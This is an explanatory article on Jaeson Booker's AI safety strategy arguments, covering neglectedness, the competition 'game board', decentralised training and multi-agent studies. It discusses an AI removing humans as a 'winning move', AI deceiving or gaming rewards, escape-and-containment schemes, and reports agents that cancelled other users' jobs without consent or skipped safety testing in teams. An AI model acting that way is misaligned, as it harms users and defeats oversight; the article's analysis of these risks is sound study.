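# Jaeson Booker on the neglected parts of AI safety strategy

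## The 2023 case that strategy itself is neglected

Jaeson Booker is a software engineer and independent researcher in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Since 2023 he has argued that the field neglects strategy, meaning work on which safety efforts to pursue, in what order and by whom, rather than the technical research or policy drafting itself. He also thinks that safety researchers study too little of the competition among companies building AI, and that the field's funding comes from too few donors. He made these arguments in forum posts, comments and funding applications, and several are closer to sketches than to finished proposals.

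Three websites carry most of this material. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI, where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where money or labour does the most good. Readers of both sites vote on posts, and a post's net score is its karma. On Manifund, people ask the public to fund charitable projects, and each listing shows a goal, the sum raised so far and a comment thread. For example, Remmelt Ellen's listing, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, had raised $45,115 of its $300,000 goal. Ellen told donors that $40,000 would pay for 25 projects, while the full sum would cover stipends for 40.

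Booker came to AI safety from blockchain engineering. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep in agreement without a central authority. On the developer site Devfolio, he described several projects on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs, including a protocol for handling company shares and an application on a file system that spreads storage over many machines. He had also been a teaching assistant for a university blockchain course. He entered safety research through training programmes. The prospectus of the AI Safety Research Fund, a grantmaker he later set up, mentions two of them. One is AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme in which teams work on pre-selected projects. The other is online training run by John Wentworth, who researches alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Wentworth ran it for MATS, a programme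 that pairs junior researchers with established mentors.

An account named Prometheus posted most of the 2023 arguments. Prometheus is probably Booker, but the evidence is indirect, and no byline links the two names. Prometheus announced a new organisation called AI Safety Strategy on the EA Forum, and Booker described himself on Manifund as its founder. *Slaying the Hydra*, another Prometheus post, proposes a remedy for dangerous competition in AI that borrows from the way blockchains reach agreement. That idea would fit Booker's background as an Ethereum developer, but plenty of other people on these forums might have had it too. It is therefore safest to credit the posts to Prometheus.

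### What neglectedness means

Effective altruists usually compare problems by importance (how much good it would do to solve the problem), tractability (how far extra effort would go towards solving it) and neglectedness (how little money and labour it receives already). A common way to combine them is a product:

good done per extra worker = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more workers) × (% more workers per extra worker)

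The last factor is neglectedness. One recruit raises the labour of a ten-person field by 10%, compared with 0.1% for a field of a thousand. If the other two factors are equal, the recruit does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field, which is why this audience gives so much weight to a claim that "almost no one" works on something. The claim can mislead, because neglectedness in the formula grows without limit as the number of existing workers approaches zero. A problem that nobody works on because nobody can make progress on it will look very promising unless someone estimates tractability separately.

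Some effective altruists have turned against neglectedness for roughly this reason. In a comment with 122 karma on the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page, one user argued that people overuse neglectedness and should look directly at importance and tractability. On this view, a crowded field is only evidence that others have already taken the most cost-effective opportunities, which is useful for scanning thousands of causes but a poor substitute for examining one. Prometheus wrote in a forum reply that many effective altruists would drop their current work if enough other people took it up. Prometheus usually shared this way of thinking but thought it had problems, since ambitious people elsewhere do the opposite and hurry towards whatever they expect a rival to reach first.

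### The organisation and its four strands

In announcing AI Safety Strategy, Prometheus argued that the field was extremely neglected, with very few organisations focused on AI strategy and almost no one working on it full time. The new group would combine governance, the recruitment and training of newcomers, and plans for alignment, and look for an approach that covered them all at once. Its stated goal was a stable equilibrium in which humanity survives and flourishes as machine intelligence rises. Prometheus compared the group to a ship's navigators, which conveys why strategy might be important but not why a small team could do it well. Prometheus said little else about tractability, but did divide the work into four strands.

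The first was to lengthen timelines, meaning the time before very powerful AI arrives. The organisation would write policies to do this and try to get them adopted, either as a single pivotal law or as many small measures whose delays add up. It wanted people who could draft policy and people who could get drafts to those with the power to enact them. The extra time was supposed to reduce risk by giving researchers a better chance of finding safer designs before companies build dangerous ones.

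Michael Dickens, who later reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, took seriously two objections to delaying AI: delay postpones benefits such as medical advances, and AI might prevent catastrophes from other sources. He answered that losing a few decades of benefits matters little compared with the risk of extinction, provided one values future generations about as much as present ones, and that most people who study such risks consider the danger from AI ten to a hundred times greater than all the others combined. A reader who rejects either premise has much less reason to want longer timelines. Dickens also acknowledged, but did not try to resolve, the concern that national rules slow careful developers and leave reckless ones alone, and he preferred global cooperation for that reason.

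Prometheus made coordination a separate strand, covering relations between governments, between AI companies, and between the parts of a single government that must agree before a law can pass. The organisation might bring companies and governments together to create monitoring agencies, or put legislators in touch with safety researchers who could advise on risk assessment and requirements for independent audits. It wanted a few part-time helpers for this and perhaps one full-time hire with a strong background in international relations. It hoped agreements would let companies cooperate on safety and leave fewer openings for rogue actors. One full-time specialist is very little for work that ranges from international diplomacy to legislative liaison, and Prometheus conceded that these were "tall orders". In *Slaying the Hydra* the same account was far gloomier, arguing that neither governments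 nor treaties can adapt at the speed of AI, although the Prometheus plan relied on both.

The strand on accelerating alignment was more modest, and Prometheus had already started on it. The organisation would act mainly as a go-between, telling new recruits where to get training, trainers what research organisations look for, and research organisations where to hire. It might also send people to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps founders start charities, to set up their own research groups. Prometheus was working with some of the new training organisations and had passed on people whom the account's owner had advised. The staff would be part-time helpers or advisers, ideally one from each of these areas. Faster hiring would mean more alignment research in whatever time remained.

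The last strand, long-term plans, covered what should happen if someone finds a safe route to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) and then to superintelligence. Prometheus wanted experts in game theory or ethical philosophy, possibly with a board of advisers, to look for outcomes that rival parties could all accept. Finding such outcomes early would lower the chance of violence later and make it easier to slow down now.

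Prometheus offered no model of the second effect, but a simple one shows how it could work. Suppose a developer values winning the race at W and losing it at L, and that cutting corners on safety raises its chance of winning by p. Cutting corners then gains it p × (W − L), which it weighs against the added danger of an accident. A credible promise that the losers will share in the benefits raises L and so weakens the temptation, even if p stays the same. Such a promise may be hard to make credible, because a winner with superintelligent AI might have no need to keep it. Designing rules under which self-interested parties keep their promises is a task for mechanism design, a branch of economics whose application to AI Prometheus called "severely under-researched".

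The announcement drew 8 karma and no comments. The group relied on volunteers until it could find funding, and all it had so far was a Discord chat group, a projects board and a first policy report. Booker meanwhile asked for money on Manifund to attend an event called AI Conclave. Replying there to a commenter, Chris Leong, in about late 2023, he described strategy as "a synthesis of ideas" and a matter of finding the right people to build projects with, and doubted that he could assemble a strategy organisation without working with people in person. His view is reasonable, and it suggests that a volunteer group on Discord was poorly suited to the work.

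Booker seems to have let the organisation lapse. By mid-2025 he was working full time on the AI Safety Research Fund, and in November 2026 his Manifund biography described him as a former software engineer, AI researcher and startup founder, with no mention of AI Safety Strategy. The organisation's failure to grow is weak evidence about the argument behind it, because funders may have disagreed that strategy was neglected, agreed but doubted this team, or never seen the post.

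### Who was already working on strategy

Taken literally, the claim that almost no one worked on strategy full time was too strong. By 2023 Rethink Priorities had an AI governance and strategy team. The Centre for the Governance of AI studied how states and companies might manage AI, AI Impacts investigated when and how advanced AI might arrive, and Convergence Analysis did strategy research on existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a similarly permanent disaster). These groups were small, but they employed people to work on the questions that Prometheus raised.

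Grant records give a rough idea of how much funding AI strategy received. A report on the Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists grants from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund was then a common source of money for individuals in AI safety, but it has since closed, and a Transformative AI Fund is its named successor (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*). Two of the listed grants mention AI strategy by name. Alexander Lintz received $69,940 for six months of work on distillation and coordination in AI governance and strategy, and Will Aldred received $40,250, partly to study nuclear risk and partly to build skills in AI strategy. The two grants total about $110,000, or just under 1% of the $12.16 million that the fund paid out.

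That figure is a minimum, in part because another 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. The Centre for the Governance of AI also received $401,537 for a new academic group, and most definitions would count some of its research as strategy. Other grants paid people to compare approaches to alignment, which is surely part of deciding what the field should do. Three people received $26,000 to review research agendas for three weeks, and Jack Ryan received $25,000 to evaluate agendas in alignment theory. But apart from the grant to the Centre, these were short stipends to individuals. If Prometheus meant that hardly anyone had a permanent job weighing technical research, governance and recruitment against one another, the record fits that claim fairly well.

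Defending the claim this way weakens the case for the organisation's own plan, because much of that plan was not strategy in the narrow sense. Drafting laws and getting them passed is policy work, and matching recruits to employers is field-building, which funders were already supporting on a larger scale. The same fund gave $316,000 to MATS, $280,200 to the PIBBSS research fellowship in two grants, $234,121 to a trial of a London organisation that aimed to increase the number of safety researchers tenfold, and $72,500 for stipends at AI Safety Camp. Those five grants total about $900,000, roughly eight times what the two strategy grants received. The case for neglect is strongest for the long-term plans and for having one team look across all four strands, and weakest for the pipeline of recruits, the part Prometheus had begun.

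The later review by Dickens, which covered 34 areas of interest and identified 77 organisations, offers a partial check. Its main finding on AI risk was that policy advocacy and communication are neglected. Based on quick estimates, the executive summary prepared by Rethink Priorities put funding for this work at less than a tenth of research funding. Dickens also cited Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, from LinkedIn data, that AI governance researchers outnumber advocates three to one. Dickens wanted more people to write legislation and talk to policymakers about extinction risk, which is close to what Prometheus had proposed under the heading of longer timelines.

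Dickens's reasoning, by contrast, favours hiring a lobbyist before a strategist. He spent little time on which policies are best, because he thought that many different ones could help and that advocates were scarcer. He wrote that more policy research would be valuable, but probably with diminishing returns, and that research is most useful when timelines are long, which he doubted they are. Yet his review is itself strategy work. Rethink Priorities commissioned it to find out where extra money or staff would reduce risk most, and argued that the field needs such scans repeatedly. An established organisation was by then paying for the kind of work that Prometheus had wanted, though only for three months of one person's time.

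His evidence of neglect is also weaker than the counts of areas and organisations make it look. Dickens examined only two areas closely, advocacy about existential risk from AI and the welfare of animals after transformative AI. He had no background in policy, and he wrote that he had made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into research versus policy and advocacy. He chose to look at advocacy because he already believed it was neglected. Prometheus had reasoned about strategy in much the same way about two years earlier, with even fewer numbers.

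## The argument for changing the rules of AI competition

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Booker argued that the danger comes more from the competition among developers than from any one developer. He called the rules and incentives of that competition the "game board." His later Manifund funding application, *Research and engineering multi agent alignment*, lists the Prometheus account on LessWrong as his, which is direct evidence that he wrote the 2023 posts.

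### The hydra argument

Booker asked readers to imagine that DeepMind is about to destroy the world and somebody persuades it to halt training. This prevents one catastrophe, but OpenAI and Facebook's AI lab are still racing, and new companies soon join them, much as a hydra grows new heads when one is cut off. Each later catastrophe is harder to prevent because there are more developers to watch.

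Booker compared AI to a chess game in which pieces keep turning into rooks and then queens. As systems become more powerful, developers have more possible moves, and eventually some of those moves can end the game for everyone. He also expected the moves to come faster, as in blitz chess, where players take more risks and make more errors.

Booker thought the game would stay unstable until someone made a winning move, meaning one that stops the other players from making dangerous moves. The easiest way to do that is to remove the other players. For an AI, this would mean removing humans, who could otherwise build a more powerful AI. He thought this could happen without the AI intending it or even having goals. Destroying the world only had to be the simplest way to end the game, which he thought also made it the most probable. A safe winning move would have to prevent dangerous moves while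 leaving everyone alive, which he expected to be more complicated and so less likely to happen first.

The argument is appealing partly because it does not depend on any particular account of how alignment fails, such as an AI deceiving its trainers. Even if many AI systems are safe and the first ten moves are careful, the eleventh could still be disastrous. But the argument does depend on assumptions about how risky each move is, which Booker did not quantify.

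### Does repeated risk make disaster inevitable?

Suppose that each move has some risk of causing a catastrophe, and call these risks r₁, r₂ and so on. The chance of surviving n moves is then

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

The table shows three ways in which the risk might develop. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates by Booker.

| Risk per move | Survival after 10 moves | After 100 | After 1,000 |
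|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% divided by the number of the move | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Starts at 1% and halves with each move | 98% | 98% | 98% |

With a constant risk, Booker's conclusion follows quickly. If the risk halves with each move, the risks add up to only 2%, and the chance of survival stays near 98% however long the game lasts. In the middle row, disaster is certain if play continues forever but still unlikely after a thousand moves. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the risk per move does not fall fast. Booker seems to have expected it to rise, because stronger systems have more ways to do harm. But they also give people more ways to prevent harm, such as monitoring other systems or finding security flaws before attackers do, and Booker does not weigh the two effects against each other in the post.

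The risk of disaster also depends on the chance of a safe ending. If each move has a constant chance d of ending the game in disaster and s of ending it safely, the probability that disaster comes first is d / (d + s). This is 50% if d and s are both 1%, and 20% if s is four times d. Booker thinks d is much larger than s because destruction is simpler.

That is a weak reason. Simple outcomes are more likely when something chooses among moves blindly or tries short plans before long ones, but people work hard to prevent some simple outcomes. Burning down a rival's shop is a simple way to end a business rivalry, but it is rare because most owners do not want to do it and the law punishes arson. Removing humanity may not be simple either, since an AI that still depended on power stations and chip factories would have to keep them running afterwards. The claim is still right that a catastrophe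 can happen without anyone wanting it, which is a good reason to worry about competition but does not make catastrophe the default outcome.

Booker also assumed that only a winning move can restore stability. But several countries have had nuclear weapons for decades without any of them eliminating the others, though the danger remains. His own remedy depends on something similar being possible for AI, since he wanted a stable arrangement with many players.

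### The new game board

Booker doubted that governments could keep up, and he also concluded that many people working on AI have no long-term alignment plan. Most of the plans he knew of involved making one AI far more powerful than everything else and somehow getting it to treat the others well. He doubted that humans could find such a solution, which he imagined as "a gigantic, multi-trillion parameter matrix". He therefore wanted to use mechanism design to build a new system of competition instead of looking for a way to win under the current rules. Its software would include safety rules, and its benefits would be large enough that existing players would have to join to keep up. He feared that people would build decentralised AI networks anyway, and that once a network without safeguards was running, perhaps only global surveillance could stop it.

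A standard example of mechanism design is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders gain nothing by lying about what the item is worth to them, so even selfish ones bid honestly. Blockchains also need rules that keep selfish participants honest. Existing ones reach agreement, or consensus, by using a contest or a vote to pick one computer to propose the next entry. In *Mechanism Design Approaches to Blockchain Consensus*, Gans and Holden (2022) argue that this leaves openings for attacks and for rival versions of the record. They designed extra rules for settling disputes, using the tokens that participants have put up as a deposit. Computers can check whether a blockchain transaction is valid, an advantage that AI safety lacks because nobody has an equally reliable check for whether an AI system is safe.

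Booker had sketched a first design in *Using Consensus Mechanisms as an approach to Alignment*, which he posted on 11 June 2023. It drew on futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people should vote on values and bet on beliefs. People around the world would set goals through a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that runs its voting rules as blockchain software. Each goal, such as "Reduce malaria by x%", would have a definition and an end date. Other participants would predict which policies would achieve the goal and whether people would approve of a policy after living with it. People would rate a policy within minutes at first, then after a year, ten years, a hundred years and so on. An AI would train continuously on this data to predict how humans would rate a policy. Booker reasoned that because the ratings would never end, an AI would never reach a point where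 it could safely deceive people.

This only works if the late ratings influence training. A rating due in a hundred years cannot correct a model today, and a policy that kills everyone gets no later ratings. The early ratings are plentiful but favour policies that look good immediately. Booker recognised some of these problems and worried most about proxy goals, which match human approval for a while and then diverge from it. He put the chance of the AI gaming its reward at perhaps 5%, and thought it more likely that people would gradually lose the ability to judge what they were approving. He had not decided whether humans or AI agents would carry out the policies. He called the approach "kind of awful", though no worse than most others, and proposed a small trial with play money.

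In *Slaying the Hydra* and his replies to comments, Booker moved away from a single AI at the centre, which he thought might develop goals of its own and break the system. He wanted the network's collective intelligence to grow instead. Most members would be human at first, and AI systems would gradually take on a larger part. People would be paid to contribute computing power, much as Bitcoin pays people to run computers that solve otherwise useless puzzles. As long as the network stayed more capable than any of its members, the majority could contain a rogue member.

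### Objections from readers

A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Slaying the Hydra* found the post "vague and confusing" and asked what the board was, suggesting world politics, American regulation, company policy or a cryptocurrency protocol. Booker answered that it was none of these. He wrote that the current board is adversarial, in that taking part increases the power of other players, as had happened with OpenAI and Anthropic, while the new one would be cooperative "at least at a higher level". This describes a property the new board should have but doesn't specify what to build.

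The commenter also asked how to get there, since any new system has to start from the world as it is and eventually influence the big players or win them over. They suggested "shovel-ready" ideas, such as a California ballot measure to create an oversight commission for AI companies. Booker liked the idea of having plans ready for a crisis, but thought most such plans dealt only with large companies and not with the spread of AI to many more actors. He expected existing institutions to survive but lose importance as people handed more work to AI. The network would not need their permission, just as recommendation algorithms on social media shape society without any constitution mentioning them. The comparison doesn't support his point well, because companies own those algorithms and governments can fine the companies.

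Another objection was that prediction markets might not be able to price the risk of extinction. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain approach to alignment kills everyone. The contract is worth nothing to a trader who cares only about money they can spend, because nobody would be alive to collect. Its price would therefore be close to zero at any level of risk. Booker replied that this assumed "one critical shot", whereas he had in mind gradual progress with many chances to learn. He conceded that his proposal might therefore need AI to improve slowly, without a sudden jump in capability. This is a lot to concede, because he had just argued that the game keeps speeding up. He also agreed that a market in alignment approaches would be far from a plan for solving alignment, and might only predict the next step of progress.

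On LessWrong, one commenter expected the AI competition to end either in nuclear war or with combat drones deposing every government but the winner's. The winner would need AI it could trust, and the commenter proposed using many narrowly restricted systems. Each would handle the smallest possible subtask, forget everything afterwards, flag inputs unlike its training data, and learn only offline. If one escaped its restrictions, the others could hunt it down.

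Another commenter replied that these limits would lose much of the benefit of advanced AI, which lies in broad, vaguely specified work, so a rival with fewer restrictions would win even with a somewhat worse model. The first commenter accepted the criticism but doubted that unrestricted systems would be reliable enough to trust with anything important, then admitted that a system free to redesign itself might outperform everything else while becoming impossible to audit. Booker's network faces the same difficulty, because if its safety rules make it slower or more expensive, people who join for economic reasons have a reason to leave for a network without such rules.

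### Decentralised training since 2023

Booker was right that people would build such networks. Bittensor, which Jacob Steeves founded in 2019, pays people in its own cryptocurrency for processing AI computations. Fortune (2025) described it as an attempt to repurpose the mechanics of Bitcoin. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet connections, that used Bittensor to coordinate the training and let anyone with suitable hardware join. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained conventionally on almost twice as much text.

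The run's reward system is a small working example of mechanism design. A validator applied each participant's proposed update to the model and measured how much the model's prediction error fell. It also gave a negative score if the update helped more on other data than on the data assigned to that participant, which discouraged people from copying others' work. These rules rewarded useful training but did not test whether the resulting model was safe, so the run fits Booker's warning about networks without safeguards better than it fits his hopes.

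In his consensus post, Booker also wondered whether every member could hold a piece of the system that was useless on its own. *Agora* (2026) describes something close to this. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, helped a small group of operators train an 8.6-billion-parameter model, and no single party had the complete weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This makes it hard for one member to take the model, but it does not control how the network as a whole uses it.

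The economic advantage that Booker was counting on has not appeared. Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), estimated that the largest completed internet training runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used for the leading models. These runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. Slow connections are one problem, and methods that reduce communication between computers also make training less efficient. Epoch AI found some support for the comparison with Bitcoin, whose infrastructure it valued at about $30 billion, enough to pay for a site that could train a frontier model. But the companies that can afford efficient data centres have little reason to join a less efficient network.

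These networks could still weaken regulation. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes large data centres as an attractive means of governing AI because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Epoch AI expected decentralised projects to limit how far regulators could rely on data centres for this.

Keeping power dispersed is also hard. Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter model, later left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant's founder accused Steeves of asserting personal authority over the company's part of the network. This is one side's account of a dispute, but if it is accurate, rules in software did not stop a founder from taking control, and Booker's board would have to prevent that.

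### Do groups of AI agents behave better?

Booker later planned to study the question on a small scale. His Manifund application allotted 40% of his time to multi-agent alignment and 40% to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He argued that alignment becomes simpler in a collective, because the motives of any one agent matter less than the rules of the system, and researchers would only have to interpret the interactions. His slogan was "Simple rules, complex systems". He planned one experiment on a Minecraft server where each player would consist of several AI agents, with separate agents for planning, ethics and legality. In another, a committee of language models would make plans and a fresh copy would review them.

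In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested something similar. They gave the same task either to one AI agent or to a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible because even a perfect choice of patients would have cost over $1,400 each, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

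With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete system less often, so they missed harm, and when they did see harm, they tried to fix it less often. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the estimated difference, although the link was much weaker on the news task.

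Agents that behaved fairly safely alone behaved worse together, which is evidence against the idea that alignment gets simpler in a collective. The results also support Booker's view that the rules matter, because changing how the agents were organised changed the outcome, even with the same model. The most reliable fix was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification. Group chat and mutual review, which are closer to decentralised consensus, did not reliably help. However, the agents shared a goal and had no payments or deposits at stake, so Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the incentives central to Booker's proposal.

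*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses a setting closer to his network, because each agent worked for a different user and the users competed for a shared resource. In one of four environments, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. A single agent serving everyone achieved 64% and 32%, respectively. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, while Opus 5 never did.

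Some rule changes closed the gap. In a simulated clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% for a single agent. In a group-ordering task, a software check blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for retrying alone. That check is the best evidence here for technically enforced rules. But each fix suited one environment, and Paliskara and colleagues warned that shared workspaces that arise on their own may not have a team lead or added guidance.

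Booker's claim that the majority can contain a rogue is also weaker if the agents make the same mistakes. A majority vote of 101 agents that are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if they are copies that all make the same mistakes. A talk on *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* presented a method with formal safety guarantees when most of the models are good, but the speaker had no answer to how to get good models. Booker also wanted his network to be smarter than any member, which may conflict with resisting rogues. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, agent teams tended to average the views of experts and non-experts, which made them more robust to hostile members but worse at using their best ones.

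Around late 2025 Booker wrote that cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together for mutual benefit, "currently seems to be severely underfunded", but he gave no figures. There was already some organised work on the subject. Hammond and colleagues (2025) had classified its main failures as miscoordination, conflict and collusion in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The Anthropic Fellows Program later supported both 2026 agent studies. Cost remains an obstacle for people working alone, as Booker had planned to. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and Paliskara and colleagues wrote that most researchers cannot yet afford such experiments.

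## Changed views on public outreach, capabilities research and recruitment

Booker changed his mind about some questions of strategy between 2022 and 2023. He presented the change in *Prometheus's Shortform*, written under the name Prometheus, as a conversation in which his 2022 self states a position and his 2023 self replies. The two disagree about campaigning among the general public, but they mostly agree that safety researchers had been too afraid of advancing AI. In June 2023 he also argued, in a comment thread about office perks, that the field should use money and prestige to recruit ambitious people.

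### Public outreach as a "forced move"

In 2022 Booker wanted safety researchers to be very cautious about engaging in public policy, or to avoid it if they could. Campaigns for public support worried him most. People can picture nuclear war because bombs have already gone off, and many people, or their parents, practised drills at school. He thought warning about AI was more like warning about nuclear war before anyone had invented TNT. He expected that most people wouldn't have the time or will to understand the problem, and so would demand action on something they misunderstood. AI researchers might then dismiss the concern, and governments might pass short-sighted laws that only appeared to address it.

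He also feared polarisation. He blamed well-meaning early climate campaigners for helping to make climate policy part of people's political identity. If the same happened with AI, people who had never had an opinion about it might start to favour faster development and oppose any safety policy. People with other aims could take over even a careful campaign.

By 2023 he still thought many of these worries were valid, but he now called outreach a "forced move", a chess term for a move a player has no real choice but to make, because the public was becoming alarmed whatever safety researchers did. If the researchers stayed quiet, less informed people would take the lead. Booker had also talked to many young people who were frustrated that they had nothing practical to do, and he feared they would act on their own. He thought effective altruists and LessWrong users might have an "Ivory Tower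 problem", and wanted to guide outsiders and make them feel included.

Between 2022 and 2023, Booker mainly changed what he compared a public campaign with. In 2022 he compared it with a public that hardly thought about AI, so a campaign would be to blame for any polarisation. By 2023 he thought the public might polarise even without a campaign. That risk is a good reason for safety researchers to speak up, but it doesn't show that they should lead a movement. They could also advise legislators and answer journalists' questions, and Booker did not weigh these options against each other.

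He was encouraged by polls in which people seemed very receptive to concerns about existential risk, with roughly equal shares worried across demographic groups. Later polling is more mixed. Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. That result is about AI in general, so it doesn't directly contradict him, but existential risk also came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. People may well tell a pollster that AI could cause extinction and still vote based on jobs or a local data centre.

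Neither result compares Democrats with Republicans, the split that matters most for his fear of polarisation. The political events of early 2026 are only indirect evidence about it. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, was by then a leader of the backlash against AI companies. In February he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on extinction risk. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees, had reported raising more than $75 million, with much of its backing from investors and AI executives. This looks at least as much like a fight between an industry and its critics as one between parties. But effective altruists have enemies in both camps. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley places them just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Even if somebody should lead the public, that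 is a reason to doubt that effective altruists are the right people to do it.

Booker's warning about frustrated young people looks more justified in hindsight. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk. But the man had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, so an activist group had been open to him. PauseAI condemned the attack. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, OpenAI also once locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist, who was said to be a senior member of a different group, Stop AI. That group also condemned violence. If these accounts are right, including people may not be enough to restrain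 them. These are only two cases, though, and Transformer points out that decades of climate activism did not bring a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

The commentator Anton Leicht still holds something close to Booker's 2022 position. He thinks the field's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also expects a movement that takes up everyone's concerns to drop existential risk, because the demands that draw crowds, such as a moratorium on data centres, often make poor policy. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies, much as Booker did in 2023, that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result.

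Booker had considered a related conflict after watching a public debate on AI risk in which Melanie Mitchell complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. Commenting as Prometheus, Booker wrote that he didn't know of any concrete concern about existential risk that would hurt work on short-term risks. He may be right that the policies are compatible, but Leicht's objection is about attention and bargaining. A legislator who has satisfied voters with a child-safety law may feel no need to pass one on superintelligence.

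McCoy's argument seems stronger to me than Leicht's on whether to take part, since silence would not keep AI out of politics.

Leicht's worry about execution is harder to answer. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, hired the television producer John Sherman to run its public engagement. It parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down.

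### The taboo on capabilities research

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Many people in AI safety try to avoid it, because a discovery that helps a safety team may also help a company build a dangerous system sooner. In 2022 Booker strongly agreed that not advancing capabilities was a high priority. But he thought very little safety research was free of this risk, so a strict "do no harm" rule could stall safety research while capabilities kept advancing. He wanted researchers to ask whether leaving a piece of work undone would be more dangerous than doing it.

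In 2023, writing as Prometheus, he went further. He argued that many of the safety researchers' ideas that might have advanced AI were for systems that would be easier to interpret and monitor, and that because the field held back, the world got opaque models by default. He compared pursuing those systems to his own switch from cigarettes to vaping, which he considered safer but not safe.

This claim holds only if safety researchers had workable designs that they declined to pursue because of the taboo, and if those designs were good enough for companies to adopt in place of opaque models. Booker named no such design. He also wrote that the more dangerous models won because they are easier to build, which suggests that they might have won anyway. The vaping comparison leaves out that a smoker can switch alone, whereas a company that switches to a safer but weaker design may lose to one that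 doesn't. Vaping also helps only people who would otherwise smoke, just as a new AI design helps only if it replaces a worse one instead of being built alongside it.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on replacement. Let p be the chance that the safer design displaces the opaque one, B the amount by which this would lower the risk of catastrophe, and c the amount by which the research would raise the risk if it only sped up existing models. The work is worth doing if

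p × B > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (B + c)

If c is 1 percentage point, the design needs a 9% chance of displacing its rival when B is 10 points, and a 33% chance when B is 2. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a blanket taboo is hard to defend and why "it might be safer" is not enough to justify a project.

Booker thought the point was probably moot by 2023, because it was likely too late to create an entirely new paradigm in AI architectures. He did not explain why, but in the formula, p falls as companies put more money, hardware and expertise into the existing approach. His general advice to compare the risks of acting and not acting still applies without a new paradigm, for example when a safety team is deciding whether to publish a method that makes today's models both easier to monitor and more useful.

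### Pay, perks and status

The thread on recruitment began on 21 June 2023, when lincolnq (2023) argued in *Why Altruists Can't Have Nice Things* that expensive perks damage the culture of altruistic organisations by flattering staff into thinking they are elite and irreplaceable. His own company, Wave, had stopped paying for business-class upgrades and had mostly given up staff retreats in Africa that cost $3,500 or more a person. He had no strong general view on salaries, but was happy to pay for equipment and other real business expenses.

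Booker replied that high salaries and perks are critical in AI safety. Talented people know what they are worth, and if Meta's AI lab offered them business class, he would want to offer first class. He valued perks mainly because they signal that a job has high status, which attracts talent. San Francisco was full of people working more than 70 hours a week to get ahead in AI, and he wanted to direct that ambition toward alignment. He did not much care about people's motives if they made huge, demonstrable gains.

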